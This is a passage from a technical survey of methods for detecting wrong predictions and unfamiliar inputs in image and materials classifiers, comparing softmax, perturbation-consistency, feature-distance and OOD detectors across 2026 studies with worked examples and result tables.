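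With entropy as the score and 1,000 labelled images, the chosen threshold accepted 846 images, 15 of which the classifier had got wrong. The upper bound on the error rate was 4.0%. Hoeffding's inequality with the same correction would have given 9.0%, which exceeds the 5% target. On the test set, the system accepted 85% of the predictions, and 2.1% of those were wrong. With only 250 labelled images, it could accept 71%. These figures come from a single training run. The certificate covers the accepted predictions as a whole, so some kinds of accepted prediction may have error rates well above 5%.

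### Comparison with DOCTOR, ODIN and Rel-U

Sammut compared the group-based method with the three earlier detectors on six pairs of model and dataset. Each cell gives the results for the group-based method, DOCTOR, ODIN and Rel-U, in that order:

| Dataset and model | FPR at 95% TPR | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 29.2 / 24.1 / 31.4 / 27.1 | 91.0 / 91.6 / 91.7 / 92.2 | 15.1 / 15.1 / 16.1 / 16.0 |
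| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 23.9 / 22.8 / 27.0 / 26.8 | 93.2 / 93.6 / 92.6 / 90.2 | 14.1 / 14.1 / 14.0 / 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 48.9 / 48.4 / 48.3 / 46.5 | 84.8 / 86.0 / 85.5 / 82.3 | 47.8 / 48.7 / 48.6 / 44.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 44.3 / 42.1 / 42.5 / 41.2 | 85.6 / 86.8 / 87.4 / 86.7 | 41.4 / 43.1 / 44.0 / 41.6 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Tiny | 46.6 / 46.0 / 46.0 / 51.2 | 84.6 / 86.5 / 86.7 / 80.3 | 44.6 / 47.6 / 47.8 / 40.6 |
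| ImageNet, ViT-Base | 42.3 / 42.3 / 42.3 / 49.0 | 86.4 / 87.7 / 87.7 / 82.9 | 37.2 / 39.0 / 39.1 / 33.9 |

The group-based method is competitive, as Sammut says, with an AUROC 0.4 to 2.1 points below the best in each row. Its AUROC is below DOCTOR's in all six rows, perhaps because a single error rate per group cannot rank the inputs within that group. These figures measure only the ranking, not how many correct answers the conservative detector would withhold.

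In four of the six rows, Rel-U has both the worst AUROC and the best AURC. With ViT-Base, for example, its AUROC is 82.9, against 87.7 for DOCTOR, but its AURC is 33.9, against 39.0.

Such a reversal is possible because the AURC puts more weight on confident mistakes. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) expresses the AURC as an average in which each mistake has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence. A mistake ranked above 99% of all predictions has a weight of 4.6, about seven times that of a mistake in the middle. In the AUGRC, from *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, the weight is G itself, so the same mistake counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. For a fixed classifier, the AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as the AUROC, so it would rank DOCTOR above Rel-U. Rel-U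 may have fewer mistakes among its most confident predictions but rank the rest less well.

The AURC figures are hard to interpret because Sammut gives no units. The ViT-Base classifier is wrong about 20% of the time. At that error rate, an AUROC of 82.9% implies an AUGRC of 4.7%, and the AURC can't be lower than the AUGRC. The reported 33.9 therefore can't mean 3.39%, and it can't mean 33.9% either, because even a random ranking would have an AURC of only 20%. If Sammut rescaled all the values in a row the same way, their order is still valid, but that order is weak evidence for preferring Rel-U.

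The FPRs also differ from those in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, where Rel-U had a lower FPR than DOCTOR on CIFAR-10 with both networks when they were trained with cross-entropy. In Sammut's comparison, DOCTOR has the lower FPR, by 3 points with the DenseNet and 4 with the ResNet. Different tuning, differently trained networks or a different definition of the positive class could explain the change. Sammut reports no standard deviations, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

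### When the inputs change

The intervals are valid only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. Suppose half the inputs in a group are easy, with no errors, and half are hard, with a 4% chance of error. The group's error rate is 2%, and this is the rate the interval estimates. If hard inputs later make up 90% of the group, the rate rises to 3.6%, although the chance of error on each input is unchanged.

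Gupta and colleagues show how to correct for this kind of change, called covariate shift, by giving more weight to the labelled examples that have become more common. In this example, hard inputs would get a weight of 1.8 and easy ones 0.2. The correction requires knowing these weights or estimating them from unlabelled examples of the new inputs. It also widens the guaranteed margin, which grows with the square of the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. Here the ratio is 9, so the factor is 81.

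Reweighting can't help with inputs that never occur among the labelled examples. If an animal classifier labels a photo of a house number "bear" with probability 0.97, the method groups that prediction with confident predictions about real bears and gives it the same low error rate.

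## What can be added to softmax confidence: two studies of 2026

Two images with the same soft prediction get the same score from the MSP, the Gini score, entropy and Rel-U, even if the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other. To separate them, a detector needs information from outside the soft prediction. Two studies from October 2026 test different sources of this information. One uses the classifier's responses to slightly altered copies of an image, and the other uses the network's features, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the logits.

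### The record of the plain softmax score

New scores for finding mistakes have rarely beaten the MSP. Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from several fields on wildlife camera photographs, microscope images of tissue, artificially damaged images and the usual small datasets. No method did better than the MSP across this range. ConfidNet, for example, trains an extra network to predict the probability the classifier gives the true class. Its AURC was slightly better than the MSP's on CIFAR-10 (0.53% against 0.56%) but more than twice as high on the wildlife photographs (14.3% against 6.2%).

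The MSP can also look worse than it is, because the usual 32-bit precision rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.9% with 32-bit precision and 94.9% with 64-bit. A new score could therefore appear to beat the MSP by several points only because rounding affects it less.

### Checking whether the answer survives a small change

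Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, make six copies of each image, each with one change: a two-degree rotation, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, faint noise, a slight blur, or JPEG compression. They use the same six changes for every image, whereas ODIN changes each image by following the gradient of the classifier's output.

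Label stability, S, is the share of copies that keep the original label. Confidence deviation, D, is the average change in the MSP. The consistency score is ½S + ½(1 − D). If five of the six copies keep the label and the MSP moves by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.89.

The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on undamaged images, in per cent:

| Classifiers | Runs | MSP | Label stability | Consistency score |
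|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, only the last layer retrained | 48 | 87.6 | 70.0 | 81.9 |
| Vision transformers, only the last layer retrained | 36 | 89.1 | 70.7 | 85.5 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 92.0 | 78.1 | 90.4 |
| A mixed collection of 13 networks | 39 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 77.8 |
| Small ensembles that share one network | 36 | 85.1 | 67.8 | 78.6 |

The consistency score does worse than the MSP in every row, by 5.7 points in the first (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.3). The 201 runs aren't independent, since the mixed collection includes seven of the architectures from the first two rows. The score also requires seven passes through the network, and Kalita and Singh measured a slowdown of 8 to 15 times. Stronger changes made the score worse.

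Confident mistakes are the most important ones for an extra check to catch. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.9, label stability had an AUROC of 50.8%, about the same as guessing. The consistency score did better, at 69.2%, but the logit margin, which is the difference between the two highest logits, reached 77.3%.

A wrong answer can be very stable. In one experiment, Kalita and Singh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on only 2% of the available bird and cat images. It recognised 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its predicted labels for those images stayed the same under 82% of the changes.

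### Why most flips carry no new information

A short inequality helps explain these results. Write zₖ for the logit of class k on the original image and Δₖ for the amount by which the alteration changes it. Let t be the top class on the original image and γ the margin. If the altered copy gets a different label, some other class j has caught up with t:

zⱼ + Δⱼ ≥ zₜ + Δₜ, so zₜ − zⱼ ≤ Δⱼ − Δₜ.

The difference zₜ − zⱼ is at least γ, because no class was closer to the top than the runner-up. The right side is at most |Δⱼ| + |Δₜ|. For any two numbers a and b, |a| + |b| is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), so

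γ ≤ |Δⱼ| + |Δₜ| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the whole displacement, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A label can flip only if the margin is at most √2 times the displacement.

For logits of 5, 3 and 0, the margin is 2. The shortest displacement that can flip the label lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the second by 1, so that they tie at 4. Its length is √2, and multiplying that length by the constant √2 gives exactly the margin, so no smaller constant would work.

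Whether a label flips therefore depends on the displacement and the margin, and the margin can already be computed from the original logits. Consistency can add information only if the displacements differ between right and wrong answers that have the same logits. Kalita and Singh prove that if they do not differ, no score using S and D can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the original logits alone.

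They checked this on 84 runs by sorting the images into ten groups with similar margins. Within the groups, the size of the displacement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 51.5%. Mild changes seem to move the logits by about the same amount whether or not the classifier is right. (Images with equal margins can still differ in their other logits, so the check supports the explanation without proving it.)

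The inequality also yields a cheap guarantee that a label will survive the six changes. It works like a conformal interval:

1. Take a set of unlabelled images and compute √2 times the largest displacement for each.
2. Sort these values. With 999 images and a tolerance of 5%, use the 950th smallest as the threshold.
3. Certify a new image if its margin is above the threshold. This step needs no altered copies.

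If the new image comes from the same distribution, the chance that it is certified and one of the changes still flips its label is at most 5%. The highest rate in any of the 84 runs was 0.3%. The rule certified 23% of the images on average, and 98.9% of the certified answers were correct, compared with 82.6% of the others. The guarantee covers only label flips, not accuracy. Certification is just a threshold on the margin, so the higher accuracy comes from the margin's usual ability to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct.

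### Noise and attacks

Consistency helps more when the original logits are distorted. Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10C with the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10. Across all 19 kinds of corruption, the consistency score was slightly worse than the MSP (82.8% against 83.5%). It beat the margin by 5 to 11 points on the four kinds of noise but was about 4 points worse on blurred images.

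Noise made these networks overconfident, with average confidence 38 points above their accuracy. Blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score based on the blurred copy alone had an AUROC of 87.8% on noisy images, compared with 75.3% for the margin.

Kalita and Singh also trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. Its gain over confidence alone on noisy images depended on the labelled examples used to fit it:

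| Examples used to fit the combination | Gain in AUROC on noise, in points |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 13 |
| All other kinds of damage, including other noise | 6.7 |
| All other kinds of damage, without any noise | 0.2 |
| Undamaged images only | 0.9 |

When blur was the unseen family, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 4.6 points. Kalita and Singh conclude that consistency helps only under a shift that someone has already observed and labelled. This is true of the fitted combination, but the consistency score alone uses a fixed formula and still beat the margin on noise. A user would need to know that the images are noisy before relying on it, because the margin is at least as good for most other damage.

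Adversarial attacks deliberately distort the logits. This study used projected gradient descent with ten small steps. When each pixel could change by at most 2/255, the consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 83%, compared with 37% for the MSP. Kalita and Singh had predicted this advantage before running the experiment, and it appeared in all 42 runs.

The MSP was usually higher for the attacked image than for the unattacked one. With a limit of 8/255, the MSP's AUROC fell to 2% and the consistency score's to 73%. A detector that flagged the highest MSPs would have reached 98% at that limit, so the MSP did separate attacked from unattacked images, but in the opposite direction from the usual one. However, that rule would reject many of the classifier's best answers on ordinary images, and at 2/255 it would reach only 63%.

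Measuring how far the altered copies move the network's features worked better than counting flipped labels, and gave AUROCs of 89% to 94%. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it by looking for wrong answers that stay the same across the altered copies, but far fewer of those attacks fooled the classifier in the study's test.

### CANARY: distance within the predicted class

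Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, look in the features for information that the MSP misses. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 describes each image with 768 numbers, and the MSP reduces them to one. Near any given image, small changes to the features affect the MSP along only one direction, and changes in the other 767 leave it the same to a first approximation. This is true of any score that is a single number, so it follows only that the features contain more information than the MSP. Experiments are needed to find which of that information is useful.

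Their detector, CANARY, works with a frozen classifier:

1. Collect the features of the training images that the classifier gets right. Use principal component analysis to find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove those directions. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256.
2. Store what remains of each training image, sorted by class.
3. For a new image, remove the same directions and measure the distance to the 100th nearest stored example of the predicted class.
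4. Convert the distance into a percentile, r, the share of correctly classified validation images that lie farther away. Convert the MSP into a percentile, m, the share of those images whose MSP is no higher.
5. Compute w · ln m + (1 − w) · ln r, and flag the answer if the result is low.

Only the weight w is tuned for each network, and clean validation images are enough to choose it. Suppose an image has m = 0.6 but lies unusually far from its predicted class, with r = 0.02. With w = 0.8, it gets the same score as an image at an ordinary distance (r = 0.5) with m = 0.27. With w = 0.95, the equivalent m is 0.51, so distance matters much less.

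### Why most feature distances become redundant

Training pushes the classes apart along the directions that the last layer uses to distinguish them. Differences along these directions make up most of the ordinary distance between features, so an image far from the examples of its predicted class often lies close to another class. Such an image usually has a low MSP already.

Shin and Kim show the overlap by comparing distance scores before and after combining them with the MSP. Alone, the distance score had an AUROC 5.6 points higher when it used only examples of the predicted class instead of all training images. Combining the scores with the MSP reduced this advantage to about 0.2 points. The choice of examples still mattered on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. For ViT-B/16, adding the distance to all training images gave a worse score than the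 MSP alone, while adding the distance within the predicted class gave a better one.

Shin and Kim argue that a detector avoids this redundancy only by removing the main directions, but one of their tests weakens the claim. The combined AUROC varied by at most 0.21 points whether they removed no directions or 90% of them. The tuned combination seems to handle most of the overlap by itself, and removing the directions mainly saves storage and computation.

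A small experiment by Gogulapati combined the scores differently, with a logistic regression. Using the MSP and entropy, the regression had an AUROC of 92.4% on CIFAR-10. When it also used the distance between an image's features and the average features of the predicted class, the AUROC fell to 88.1%, and mistakes among the 5,000 most trusted answers rose from 8 to 34. If the distance had merely been redundant, the result would not have changed. Gogulapati suggests that noise in the distance reordered the many confident answers, whose MSPs are almost equal, and that fitting the regression to error probabilities did not protect their ranking. CANARY chooses its weight by AUROC, so it can give a poor distance very little influence.

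### How large CANARY's gains are

Shin and Kim tested each of five networks on 77 sets of shifted images. Seventy-five of the sets contain ImageNet photographs with one of 15 kinds of damage at one of five levels. The other two are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects. The main measure is the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the lowest value possible at the same accuracy. By this measure, CANARY matched or improved on the MSP in 382 of the 385 cases. By AUROC, it did so in 379, and the largest loss was 0.02 points.

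The AUROCs, in per cent, show how small many of these improvements are:

| Network | MSP on clean images | Weight w | Average on shifted images, MSP → CANARY | Gain on ImageNet-R, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8 | 0.95 | 85.37 → 85.45 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.6 | 0.95 | 83.89 → 84.01 | 0.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1 | 0.80 | 85.31 → 85.76 | 1.5 |
| Swin-B | 86.1 | 0.80 | 82.98 → 83.77 | 1.9 |
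| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8 | 0.70 | 83.18 → 84.06 | 2.8 |

On average, CANARY correctly orders about 8 more of every 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer for ViT-B/16, and 88 more for EfficientNet-B4. Of the 382 cases, 375 are damaged versions of the same photographs, so the evidence is less broad than the count makes it look.

None of the 385 cases consists of ordinary clean images. The gain on clean images is probably tiny for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, because the best weight there was 0.95, which keeps the ranking close to the MSP's. Even on noisy images, the average gain for ViT-B/16 was only 0.02 points.

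The gains tend to be larger for networks whose MSP ranks clean images less well. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law and test it with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ in their final training. The version with an MSP AUROC of 87.8% gained 0.08 points, and the one with 86.5% gained 0.42. The architecture can't explain this difference, but the features could, because the final training changes them as well as the MSP.

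CANARY is reliable, but it is not always the strongest detector. On ImageNet-R, where it helps most, fDBD, a detector based on the distance to the boundaries between classes, had a higher AUROC on all five networks. For ViT-B/16, fDBD reached 85.6% and CANARY 82.9%. But fDBD fell below the MSP in most of the 385 cases, by up to 6.6 points. CANARY can miss errors on images whose features look typical of the wrong class. It needs little storage and computing time, about 0.6 gigabytes of stored examples and 50 microseconds per image for ViT-B/16.

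*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on clean data. Its method, DuFP, computes two scores from the features. One compares the predicted class with its closest rival, and the other measures how sparse the predicted class's training examples are around the input. The paper reports how early each method's ranking places the mistakes, which can be converted to an AUROC given the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC is 85.9% for DuFP and 83.8% for the MSP. The figures are 92.1% and 91.5% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and 96.0% and 91.1% on encyclopedia articles.

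Neither paper tests the other's method, so the difference from CANARY may come from the networks. DuFP also rescales its scores over the whole test set. This suits its purpose, choosing which inputs to label first, but a system that receives one input at a time would need a fixed scale.

### What remains for scores based on the softmax output

Three of the 2026 papers on additions to the MSP use DOCTOR's Gini score as a baseline, and it performs almost exactly like the MSP. On CIFAR-10C, Kalita and Singh report AUROCs of 83.6% for DOCTOR and 83.5% for the MSP. In Shin and Kim's tests on ViT-B/16, DOCTOR averages 85.1% and the MSP 85.4%, and DOCTOR matches or beats the MSP in only 59 of 385 cases. Li and colleagues call the same score DeepGini. On their six clean test sets, two of which contain text, it differs from the MSP by less than 0.03 points on a 100-point scale.

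No score computed only from the soft prediction can rank errors better than the true probability of error given that prediction. A better formula can help when the MSP falls far short of this limit, as tuning the temperature did for some of the ImageNet classifiers studied by Cattelan and Silva. Rel-U's learned weights are another attempt to approach the limit. No choice of weights or temperature can separate a right answer from a wrong one if their soft predictions are identical.

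These comparisons leave out DOCTOR's gradient step, which produced most of its improvement in the original experiments on images. The step measures how the output responds to a change in the input, so it adds information that the soft prediction doesn't contain. Kalita and Singh's results for fixed changes don't settle whether a change tailored to each image would do better on the same networks.

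Someone who receives only probabilities from a commercial service can't compute CANARY's distances, but can send altered copies of an image and average the probabilities over them. This worked better than counting how often the label changed. With mirrored and slightly shifted copies, the average confidence had an AUROC of 93.9% on the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.0% for the MSP. On the mixed collection of 13 networks, both had an AUROC of 86.5%.

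## Whether an unfamiliar input is a wrong prediction

CANARY uses distances between features to find mistakes, but most distance scores come from OOD detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that neither these scores nor scores based on the soft prediction can reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. Training teaches a classifier to separate its own classes from each other but doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else, so it may treat an obviously foreign object as a typical member of a known class.

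### Ambiguity, distance and unfamiliarity

Scores such as the MSP and entropy measure how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels to assign, but a familiar input can also be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard on it, and a good classifier should divide its probability between those classes. In the paper, when the in-distribution images were all of this kind, uncertainty scores separated them from photographs of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

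An input can also be unfamiliar without being ambiguous. A small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, and the distribution of its confidence was almost identical for these dogs and for real trucks, so no threshold on uncertainty could separate the two groups. Larger networks trained on ImageNet were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs. Across 14 models and three OOD sets, MSP thresholds that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images.

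Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy without learning to tell cats from dogs, so the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

The paper trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images to test how well the features could separate the two at best. Even after training on OOD images, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might do better.

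Distance scores also lose accuracy by counting differences unrelated to unfamiliarity. Keeping only the directions that worked best for a particular OOD set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and wildlife photographs. A user who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can't choose the right directions, just as they can't tune ODIN's step size.

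### Larger models, ensembles and extra training data

Larger models reduce the problem. On ImageNet-OOD, the MSP accepted 83% of the OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 56% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data. Using the largest logit instead of the MSP lowered DINOv2's rate to 45%. Even the linear classifier trained on OOD images fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC with DINOv2's features. Some gains from pretraining may also occur because the OOD images are no longer unfamiliar. Several models improved sharply after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that supplied the photographs in ImageNet-OOD.

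The paper's objection to ensembles concerns epistemic uncertainty. It argues that with unlimited in-distribution data, a model becomes certain of its parameters, so this uncertainty disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In its experiment, a network with a Bayesian last layer became worse at OOD detection as the training set grew, and approached the performance of a single network. The paper extends this conclusion to ensembles by argument, without an experiment. But Young proved that an ensemble's disagreement can vanish while the true epistemic uncertainty remains, so the objection applies better to the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty than to the concept.

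Outlier exposure adds out-of-distribution images to the training data and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly across the classes for those images. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this improved detection of most sets of new classes, though not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on new versions of familiar classes, such as damaged images. The network had learned to assign low confidence to a wide range of unusual pictures, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly.

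Adding a class for "anything else" works only if the examples of that class resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later. In the paper, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as OOD. It failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Modelling the density of the training data doesn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is OOD depends on the ratio

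p(x | OOD) / p(x | in-distribution),

and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points −2 and 2 have the same density under the training distribution, so a density detector gives them the same score. But the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and about 0.002 at −2. If half of all inputs are OOD, the chance of being OOD is 88% at the first point and 0.2% at the second.

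### When the user cares only about errors

A defender of uncertainty scores can reply that many users want to know whether an answer is wrong and don't care where the input came from. For them, withholding the answer for an ambiguous photograph is often sensible, since the chance of error is high. Accepting an unfamiliar input is also fine if the model answers correctly.

One of the critique's own examples supports this reply. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. The task and its three possible answers are the same in SNLI, so many of the accepted answers may have been right. The critique also advises users to decide whether they want a model to handle a change in its inputs or flag it.

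More support comes from Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, who applied 21 post-hoc detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For three of the detectors, they report how well each pair of groups can be told apart. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, and GRAM compares statistics from many layers with those of the training data. The AUROCs, in per cent, are averages over the networks and four kinds of OOD images:

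| Score | Correct vs wrong answers | Correct answers vs OOD | Wrong answers vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| KNN | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The usual OOD test treats wrong answers to in-distribution images as cases to accept, so it penalises the MSP for giving them low scores. Someone who wants to reject both wrong answers and OOD images would ignore the last column. If each group makes up half of the cases to reject, the AUROC is the average of the first two columns: 88% for the MSP, 76% for KNN and 70% for GRAM. The MSP has the highest AUROC for any mixture of the two groups. This comparison covers only three detectors, but it shows that a better OOD detector can be worse at detecting unreliable answers.

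The reply fails when the input belongs to an unknown class. If a classifier that has no class for dogs labels a dog "truck", the input is unfamiliar and the prediction is wrong, but the classifier's confidence shows neither.

### Materials unlike the training data

A regression model has no list of known classes, so its prediction for an unfamiliar input may still be accurate. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested OOD detectors on graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as a network of atoms and predict one of its properties. They used five properties, including refractive index and stiffness, and four network designs. For each combination, they held out one kind of material at a time, such as nitrides or cubic crystals, and treated it as OOD. Removing groups with too few materials left 264 settings.

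All 15 unsupervised detectors had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance. The best, which uses the cosine similarity between a material's features and those of the most similar training example, averaged 53.1%. Yu and colleagues also trained two supervised classifiers, called probes, on features labelled as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. These averaged only about 54%.

The probes' results differed greatly between properties. For refractive index and shear modulus, the probes averaged about 60% and came close to 100% in some settings, so the features sometimes held information that the detectors missed. For bulk modulus, formation energy and phonon frequency, the probes stayed at about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict bulk modulus from density and average bond stiffness, so it need not preserve the details that distinguish kinds of material.

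The result for formation energy is surprising because one of its tests separates materials with oxygen from those without, and a network that predicts formation energy well should represent which elements are present. An independent check would be useful before concluding that the information is absent.

Detection improved when unfamiliar materials led to larger errors. For each setting, Yu and colleagues calculated

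log₁₀(average OOD error / average in-distribution error)

and fitted a straight line relating it to the AUROC. Among the 153 settings where the OOD error was larger, the slope for the cosine detector was 0.60. This means that doubling the ratio went with an AUROC about 18 points higher. The line explained 45% of the variation among these settings, and 27% among all 264.

In the other 111 settings, the networks predicted the unfamiliar materials at least as accurately as the familiar ones. For example, the ALIGNN network's average error in refractive index fell from 0.33 to 0.26 when nitrides were the unfamiliar group, but rose from 0.49 to 1.56 when halides were. A perfect OOD detector would reject the nitrides even though the network predicted them more accurately than the familiar materials. A low AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't always mean that a detector has missed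 unreliable predictions.

An abstention test measured this more directly. On a scale where 0 means rejecting predictions at random and 1 means rejecting them in order of actual error, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. No detector can reach 1 in practice because part of each error is random. Still, the detectors were more useful for finding large errors than their near-chance AUROCs suggest.

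For regression, these results favour estimating the error itself over checking whether an input is unfamiliar. They don't show that the error-distribution detectors of Altieri and colleagues would work on new kinds of material, because MOOD tests only scores computed from features. A user also can't calculate the gap in error beforehand to decide whether to trust a detector, because that requires the true values.

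### Unfamiliar images inside ImageNet

Some images in ImageNet's validation set belong to none of its thousand classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) turned these labelling errors into an OOD test. They began with 2,597 images that an earlier review had not assigned to any ImageNet class. Two annotators examined each image using reverse image search and an AI-generated description, and a third helped settle disagreements. The researchers kept 655 images that clearly showed something outside the thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish originally labelled as an electric ray.

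Across eight supervised classifiers and 21 detectors, the lowest FPR at a TPR of 95% was 64.4%, so even the best combination accepted nearly two thirds of the unfamiliar images. With the classifier EVA02-L, the best detector accepted 65.0% of them, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, an earlier OOD set that was also checked by hand. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector using the test images, so someone who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

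These images are difficult partly because they were selected from images that people had already confused with ImageNet classes, so the figures are a poor estimate for unfamiliar images in general. The figures do show what happens when an unknown object resembles a known one, and in these cases every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

Models that match images with text did better when Rozumnyi and colleagues gave them names for things outside ImageNet. The score is

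s = K / (K + U),

where K adds up exp(similarity / 0.01) over the known class names, and U does the same over the other names. Suppose the fish has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.32 to "Denison barb". Counting only these two names, s is 12%, so the detector flags the image. If "Denison barb" isn't on the list and the closest other name has a similarity of 0.25, s rises to 99% and the detector accepts it.

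A language model supplied about 19,600 names of things similar to ImageNet classes. With this list, the best image–text model accepted 51.3% of the unfamiliar images. With the correct names of the 522 unfamiliar classes, it accepted only 6.0%. The model's features could distinguish nearly all the images, but the detector needed the correct names to compare them with. The same information is missing when the numerator of the density ratio is unknown.

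### The effect of the training recipe

The ranking of detectors also depends on how the classifier was trained. The 56 networks of Krumpl and colleagues share one architecture and one training set, but differ in details such as the training schedule and how images are altered during training. OOD detection improved with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, which is clear evidence that the improvement stops, though only weak evidence of a decline.

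Training recipes that blend images, such as Mixup, can raise accuracy while making the features and logits of different inputs more alike. This hurts detectors that rely on particular patterns of activation. SCALE, which did best on a ResNet-50 in Gursoy and Mansard's comparison, also had the best average rank here, but its results varied widely between recipes. Like several other detectors, it was at or near its best on the original recipe, probably because its developers designed it for networks trained that way.

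The kind of OOD image accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC. The particular pairing of recipe and detector accounted for 21%, far more than the recipe or the detector alone. A published ranking of detectors based on one network is therefore a weak guide for someone who uses a different recipe.

Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors such as KNN and GRAM for networks trained in unusual ways, because their results are more stable. GRAM's performance dropped by only 1.7% on average compared with the original training recipe. But it was no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers, so it would need a second score to catch ordinary mistakes.

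### Ink of the wrong colour

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found cases where an artefact was easier to detect when it looked more like the training data, the opposite of what one might expect. They trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using only photographs without ink marks or colour charts, and then tested whether 40 detectors flagged photographs that contained them. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink.

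The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many didn't notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

Most of the 40 detectors did worse when the charts' colours were unlike the lesions'. On the real skin images, performance fell by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for those based on the classifier's output or last features. The drop remained when Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts, so other differences between the photographs can't fully explain it. They also trained classifiers on chest X-rays in which the heart was either bright or artificially darkened. Squares were easier to detect when their brightness was similar to that of the heart in the training images.

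The likely cause is that many distance scores give less weight to shifts along directions in which the training data varies widely. The Mahalanobis score, for example, divides the squared difference along each direction by the variance in that direction. If black ink shifts the features by 3 along a direction with a standard deviation of 3, it adds only 1 to the squared distance, whereas a shift of 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.2 adds 25. Colour tended to vary along the high-variance directions, so even a large change in colour could add little to the distance.

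Removing five colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap between the ink colours for several feature-based detectors. Anthony and colleagues identified these directions from images with colour charts and tested on images with ink, so the correction carried over to a new artefact. The correction still requires examples of artefacts in different colours. Random colour changes during training had mixed effects, and strong changes lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

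Missing these artefacts matters for patients because the classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 points on images with black ink. But across the ink colours, the loss of accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis score detected the ink. A detector can therefore flag a harmless artefact and miss one that causes errors.

### Scoring mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together

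*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) offers two metrics that cover both problems at once, for its system with separate thresholds on an OOD score and a confidence score. The first metric, DS-F1, combines two quantities:

- precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct
- recall, the number of correct accepted answers divided by the number of in-distribution inputs

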